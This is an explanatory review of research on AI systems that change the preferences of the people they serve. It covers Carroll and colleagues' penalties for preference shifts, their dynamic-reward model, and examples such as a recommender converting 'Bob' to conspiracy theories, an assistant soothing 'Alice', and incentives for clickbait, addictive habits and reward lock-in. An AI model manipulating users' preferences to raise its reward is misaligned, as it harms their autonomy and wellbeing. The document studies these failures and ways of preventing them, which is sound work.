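In a 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues proposed an approach that also covers side effects. Before launching a new recommender, a company would predict how it would change users and penalise any changes that the company has no reason to trust.

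The method starts with records of which items earlier recommenders displayed and which ones users chose. These records do not include preferences, so the researchers assume a known choice model, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each displayed item. They train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from her history. Training favours estimates for which the choice model gives her actual next choice a high probability.

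The trained network can then simulate users of a recommender that does not yet exist. The new recommender displays some items, the network simulates a choice, and that choice is added to the history for the next round. Repeating this many times produces a forecast of how preferences would develop across the whole group.

The company compares this forecast with "safe shifts", which are ways preferences could develop that it trusts not to be especially harmful. One crude option is no change from a user's initial preferences. Another is natural preference shifts, which are the changes that would have happened without the system. Ideally, these would be the changes of someone able to see and consider all the available content. Carroll and colleagues approximate them by simulating users who receive random recommendations.

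They represent items and preferences as vectors, so the engagement value of an item x for someone with preferences u is the dot product x·u. The distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ],

where xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is her preferences under the recommender, and vₜ is what they would have been after the safe shift. D is large when she engages with items that would not have appealed to her otherwise. Subtracting the distances for both kinds of safe shift from engagement gives, after rescaling, the penalised objective

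Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·nₜ],

where u₀ is her initial preferences, nₜ is her natural ones, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. In the experiments the three terms had equal weight.

The users were simulated, and they tended to adopt preferences that suited the content they expected to see, a rule adapted from an economic model. Preferences were points on a circle. Users whose preferences lay in either of two regions chose more predictably, which made high engagement easier to obtain. Under random recommendations, preferences drifted mostly towards one of these regions. The long-horizon recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, drove preferences to the other region, where engagement was higher. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

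| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined measure | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value under users' initial or natural preferences. The penalty raised its combined score from 6.33 to 16.05, which is less impressive given that the penalised recommender was trained to maximise this score. The other rows are more informative, and they show that the penalty kept users closer to both kinds of safe shift. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30 per cent, which a company might not accept. Compared with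 the unpenalised myopic recommender, the loss was only about 8 per cent.

These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users change, which no company would have. When the researchers trained the recommenders on the learned model of users, the penalised version still did far better, with a true combined score of 15.52 against 3.36. Estimates from the learned model ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value. A company relying on such estimates could pick the safer recommender and still badly underestimate the harm done by the other.

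The test also favoured the method in some respects. The researchers had the users' true choice model, although predictions held up fairly well with a somewhat wrong one. Much of the training data came from recommenders that acted largely at random, which made natural shifts easier to predict. Real platforms, though, mostly have records of how people behave with recommenders designed to engage them.

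Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but random recommendations unsatisfactory. Some people welcome a shift that a recommender causes. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A penalty based on his initial preferences would discourage a recipe service from helping him to like them. Ashton and Franklin make the same complaint about path-specific objectives and the counterfactual designs of Everitt and colleagues, since a causal diagram can show that a recommender caused a shift but not whether the person wanted it.

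### Evidence from real data

Later studies have tested parts of this approach on real data. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) studied a recommender that never displays harmful items, although users can reject its suggestions and find such items elsewhere. The recommender maximises the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm. They proved that if preferences are fixed, recommending the items a user likes most is optimal for every non-negative λ, because a user who clicks on a recommendation does not select a harmful item elsewhere. A harm penalty of any size therefore makes no difference to the recommendations if the designer ignores preference change.

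The result no longer holds once choices change tastes. Chee and colleagues assumed that each choice pulls a user's tastes towards the chosen item, and tested recommenders that took this into account. They used real film ratings, and classified films as harmful based on parental guidance, but their rule for how tastes change was not learned from people. Their recommenders performed up to 77 per cent better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm.

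*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) tests more directly whether old records can predict the effects of a new recommender. The researchers trained a simulator only on data from a platform's previous policy and used 200,000 synthetic users to forecast the effects of a new one. They compared the forecasts with a live experiment on 134,000 people and with records from 500,000 users after launch. The forecasts came closer to the launch figures than the live experiment did, though the experiment's margins of error were too wide for a firm comparison. This supports the simulation step in Carroll and colleagues' method only for behaviour, because the forecasts covered what users saw and selected but not their preferences.

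Researchers may also be able to observe something close to natural preference shifts in real people. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment in which a control group kept a platform's usual personalised recommendations while a treatment group received posts unrelated to their tastes. A company could use a group like the second to check its simulated baseline, though impersonal recommendations still influence the people who see them.

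The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows why a forecast made before launch may not be enough. The campaign sent users of a short-video platform sleep reminders to reduce late-night viewing, but late-night engagement rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. According to the study, users' responses gave the recommender evidence of strong demand for the content the campaign promoted. A penalty fitted to users' earlier behaviour would not have accounted for this, because the data that changed the recommender did not exist until the campaign began.

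## Which preferences an AI should serve when it can change them

A designer who penalises preference shifts has to decide which preferences to measure the system against. These could be the preferences a person started with, those she would have developed without the system or those she has now. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight possible answers. They found that each one either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system often cannot do anything.

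In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant must now override either her earlier wishes or her present ones. It may also have helped to change her mind. If soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, a system trained to maximise her satisfaction will learn to soothe her.

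### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). A DR-MDP has a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state θ, whereas an ordinary MDP has only one reward function. A person's cognitive state is anything in her mind that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. The transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) describe how an action changes both the world and the person. Each reward function can score any step, including one that occurs while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, the reward function a person has when sober can give a low score to serving her another drink when she is drunk.

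In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Scored by conspiracy-theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

Never showing Bob conspiracy theories is the best policy according to natural Bob's scores, but always showing them is best according to the other Bob's. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when, as in this example, no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

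The designer must therefore choose whose scores to use. Under real-time reward, Bob scores each step with his preferences at that moment, so the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over two steps, showing conspiracy theories totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the best policy is to convert him. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks follow roughly this rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

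If Bob scores everything by the preferences he has at the end, converting him scores higher than inaction even over a single step. The converted Bob gives the exposure 100, while natural Bob gives inaction 10.

Using Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by that standard is to keep him one. If a chance event restored his old outlook, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because the system has kept him in a state where he asks for more of the same.

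They then give a second example with the same rewards and transition probabilities. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She dislikes nudges when tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Someone who objects to converting Bob may well approve of nudging Diana, though others would find it paternalistic. A rule that depends only on the rewards and transition probabilities has to treat the two cases alike.

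One could answer that the model has left out whatever distinguishes them. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this but doubt that designers could collect all the morally relevant information and express it as reward. This would be hardest for systems like social media feeds, which may influence a person's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

### The reluctant poet

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows. In this case, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate living as a poet.

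A system that maximises reward according to Derek's initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score each further step at −10. It changes his preferences because living the life he initially wanted changes them. One can construct examples with the same structure in which the person ends up arbitrarily unhappy.

It is less clear that the system wrongs Derek than that it wrongs Bob. Derek's ambition never depended on being happy, and people do sacrifice happiness for their ambitions.

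### Influence and the length of the horizon

Judging whether a system changed a person requires knowing how that person would have developed without it. For this comparison, Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, which always takes a "do nothing" action. Under this policy, each possible sequence of the person's cognitive states has a certain probability. Another policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

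This kind of incentive includes side effects, unlike a control incentive in a causal diagram. A feed rewarded only for choosing posts at random would have this incentive if random posts happened to change readers' preferences.

A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which long horizons always lead to influence. It covers a person who starts with one of two possible reward functions and cannot return to it after switching, in a finite environment with no chance events. Suppose the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch, judged by the new reward function, than it could ever earn without switching, judged by the old one. Under real-time reward, every optimal policy then causes the switch once the horizon is long enough, because causing it loses only a limited amount of reward while the gain grows with every further step. Bob does not strictly fit the theorem,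 since he recovers when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic in his case is similar.

Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out or to increase reward, but not influence that increases it immediately. In another example, clickbait earns a higher reward than ordinary news at first, but it disillusions the user and lowers later rewards. With a horizon of one step, clickbait is the best choice for a user who is not yet disillusioned. With a longer horizon, the later losses also count, and showing news becomes better.

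YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile for a system to encourage addictive habits, a strategy that a system trained on immediate clicks might never discover. The effect of lengthening the horizon can also reverse. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is optimal only for horizons of six to fifteen steps.

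Designers can also mistake a long-horizon system for a myopic one. For example, a recommender might always pick the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, without planning its next choice. If the company retrains the predictions on the resulting sessions and the recommender then uses the new predictions, this amounts to a standard reinforcement learning procedure that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. With accurate enough predictions and a stable environment, the recommender converges on the best long-horizon policy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real recommenders may not meet these conditions.

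### Eight objectives compared

The eight objectives differ in which version of the person evaluates the system's actions.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Similar existing method | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Reinforcement learning recommenders | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Training chatbots on ratings of finished replies | Allows any influence that the final person approves of |
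| Initial reward | The person at the start | Learning a reward function once, then optimising it; some current-reward agents | Lock-in; can still change people, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Penalties based on natural preference shifts; path-specific objectives | Gives up on improving her natural development; still pushes Derek into poetry |
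| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with all influence forbidden | None (new proposal) | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Most deployed recommenders | Clickbait; weaker performance |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | Correcting for people's cognitive biases | Requires a contested choice; can still change people |
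| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | None (new proposal) | Often allows only inaction |

Existing methods resemble these objectives only loosely, because most were not designed to account for changing preferences. In chatbot training, raters judge a reply after reading all of it, so the training resembles final reward if each fragment of text counts as a step, and myopic reward if the whole reply counts as one step.

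A defender of real-time reward could say that if Bob's scores are accurate, converting him makes him better off. This assumes that rewards can be added up over time and that a point is worth the same to Bob before and after the conversion. Another example in the paper shows why the second assumption matters. A person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, yet the best policy under real-time reward influences the person at every step except the last, because every action scores higher in the influenced state.

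The defender might reply that natural Bob should have set a larger penalty if he objected so strongly. But if he raised the penalty to prevent his conversion, the other Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The privileged reward approach avoids conflicts between versions of a person by choosing in advance which version's preferences the AI should serve. A common choice is the person as they would be with full information and time for calm reflection. Franklin and colleagues point out that these conditions themselves express preferences about which preferences should count. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and they might reject a standard based on calm reflection.

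### Giving every possible self a veto

The last objective in the table tries to avoid choosing between selves. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if, for every θ the person could reach,

E_π[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≥ E_inaction[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

ParetoUD selects a policy that every version of the person expects to be at least as good as having the system do nothing. The policy is also Pareto efficient, which means that no other policy meeting this condition is better for one version without being worse for another.

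ParetoUD does allow some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits either kind of persuasion but provides no basis for choosing between them. Unless the designer adds another rule, an arbitrary tie-break could decide Taylor's career.

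Such agreement is rare in the paper's examples. Natural Bob vetoes any exposure to conspiracy theories, and tired Diana vetoes the nudges. The paper compares all eight objectives on five examples, and ParetoUD selects the default action in four of them. Selves that only manipulation could produce also have a veto. If a system could turn someone into a fanatic who objected to a helpful action, that objection would rule out the action even if the system never created the fanatic.

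A similar idea appears in the ethics of nudging, where institutions steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person nudged later judges that it made her better off. This test is much like final reward and has the same weakness, since a manipulative nudge may change how she judges. Richard Pettigrew raised that objection and suggested requiring her approval both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as generalising his condition to policies with many steps.

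Pettigrew has also proposed a less restrictive approach, in which people whose decisions will change them take a weighted average of their different selves' utilities. A large benefit to one self could then outweigh a small loss to another. Carroll and colleagues regard this as progress, but worry that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision could keep abandoning her plans. They also ask how to separate the weights from the utilities, since natural Bob's horror of becoming a conspiracy theorist already reflects how little he values that future self's satisfaction. Edna Ullmann-Margalit was more pessimistic, and questioned whether such decisions can be rational, because they change the standards by which a person would judge them.

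### How far the argument reaches

The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they cannot show how often. The authors chose the rewards and, as they acknowledge, also judged which outcomes were acceptable. When several policies were optimal, their comparison lists the one that seemed least desirable. This is reasonable when looking for possible failures, but it may make the objectives look worse than they would in practice.

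Some evidence from real users suggests that the choice of objective matters in practice. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, describes studies by the AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship over time but enjoyed it less. This would count as success if a system were rewarded for use, but not if it were rewarded for enjoyment. Gausen argues that training on short-term preferences may favour features that seem beneficial at first but harm users later.

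The model also assumes that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change the person's reward function. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with knowledge that no real designer has. Their reply is a convincing argument that better data alone cannot settle whose preferences should count, but it does not show how much harm a particular objective would cause.

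A related objection is that people have one true reward function, and that apparent changes are only moods, mistakes or new information. In the model, a change of belief counts as a change in reward if the method for learning preferences cannot distinguish the two, so correcting a false belief may count as influence. Carroll and colleagues agree that changes of belief should ideally be modelled separately. But they doubt that anyone could recover a single true reward function, because that would require an accurate model of every human bias or an unbiased person to ask.

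The inaction policy is hard to define for a system that must always show something. In its clickbait example, the paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction and admits that this is somewhat arbitrary. A different inaction policy could change which policies count as influence and which ones ParetoUD allows. The paper argues that the concept is still useful for theory, and that designers should be especially careful when they cannot find a sensible inaction policy.

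The model leaves out explicit preferences about one's own preferences. Natural Bob can score being shown conspiracy theories, but he cannot separately score the change in his own preferences. The paper suggests letting reward functions evaluate such changes. Franklin and colleagues had already distinguished preferences about what one's preferences should be from preferences about how they form. Diana might want to become someone who enjoys exercise and still object if the trainer used subliminal messages to make her one. A designer would need to know both preferences to judge whether the change was legitimate.

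### Proposals since 2024

Carroll and colleagues suggested extending their model from one person to a society whose values change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) addresses a similar question by examining how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social ties and differences within a population.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond more directly to the original paper, arguing that ParetoUD is too conservative and that designers should govern influence because they cannot avoid it. They also say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which is not quite right. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but Taylor's case shows that it may not be Pareto efficient. Their complaint that the rule is too conservative still holds in practice, because inaction is often the only option it allows.

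Under one proposal, a system should maximise an estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to limits on how it may change her. One limit is on conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another requires that she not regret the outcome too much at the end. The system must also avoid increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences, and keep her options open when it is uncertain what she wants.

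For bounded influence, they compare her expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy. If Δₜ is the distance between the two at step t, the limits are

Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ_max for every t,

where B caps the total divergence and δ_max caps the divergence at any one step.

The rule about factual errors could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the original numbers do not, because conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs and a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. The rule would not help with Derek, whose change of heart involves no factual mistake, and Kanwal and Tran explicitly exclude moral disagreements from it. The regret test has the same weakness as final reward, because a manipulated person may regret nothing, so the other limits would have to prevent the manipulation.

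Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues. But in their framework the limits apply whether or not the person holds them, and so may conflict with what she wants for herself. The framework also leaves open how to measure preferences and errors, how strict the limits should be and which baseline to use. For a teaching system, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's current course involves addiction, discrimination or violence, since protecting her agency may then require changing what she wants.
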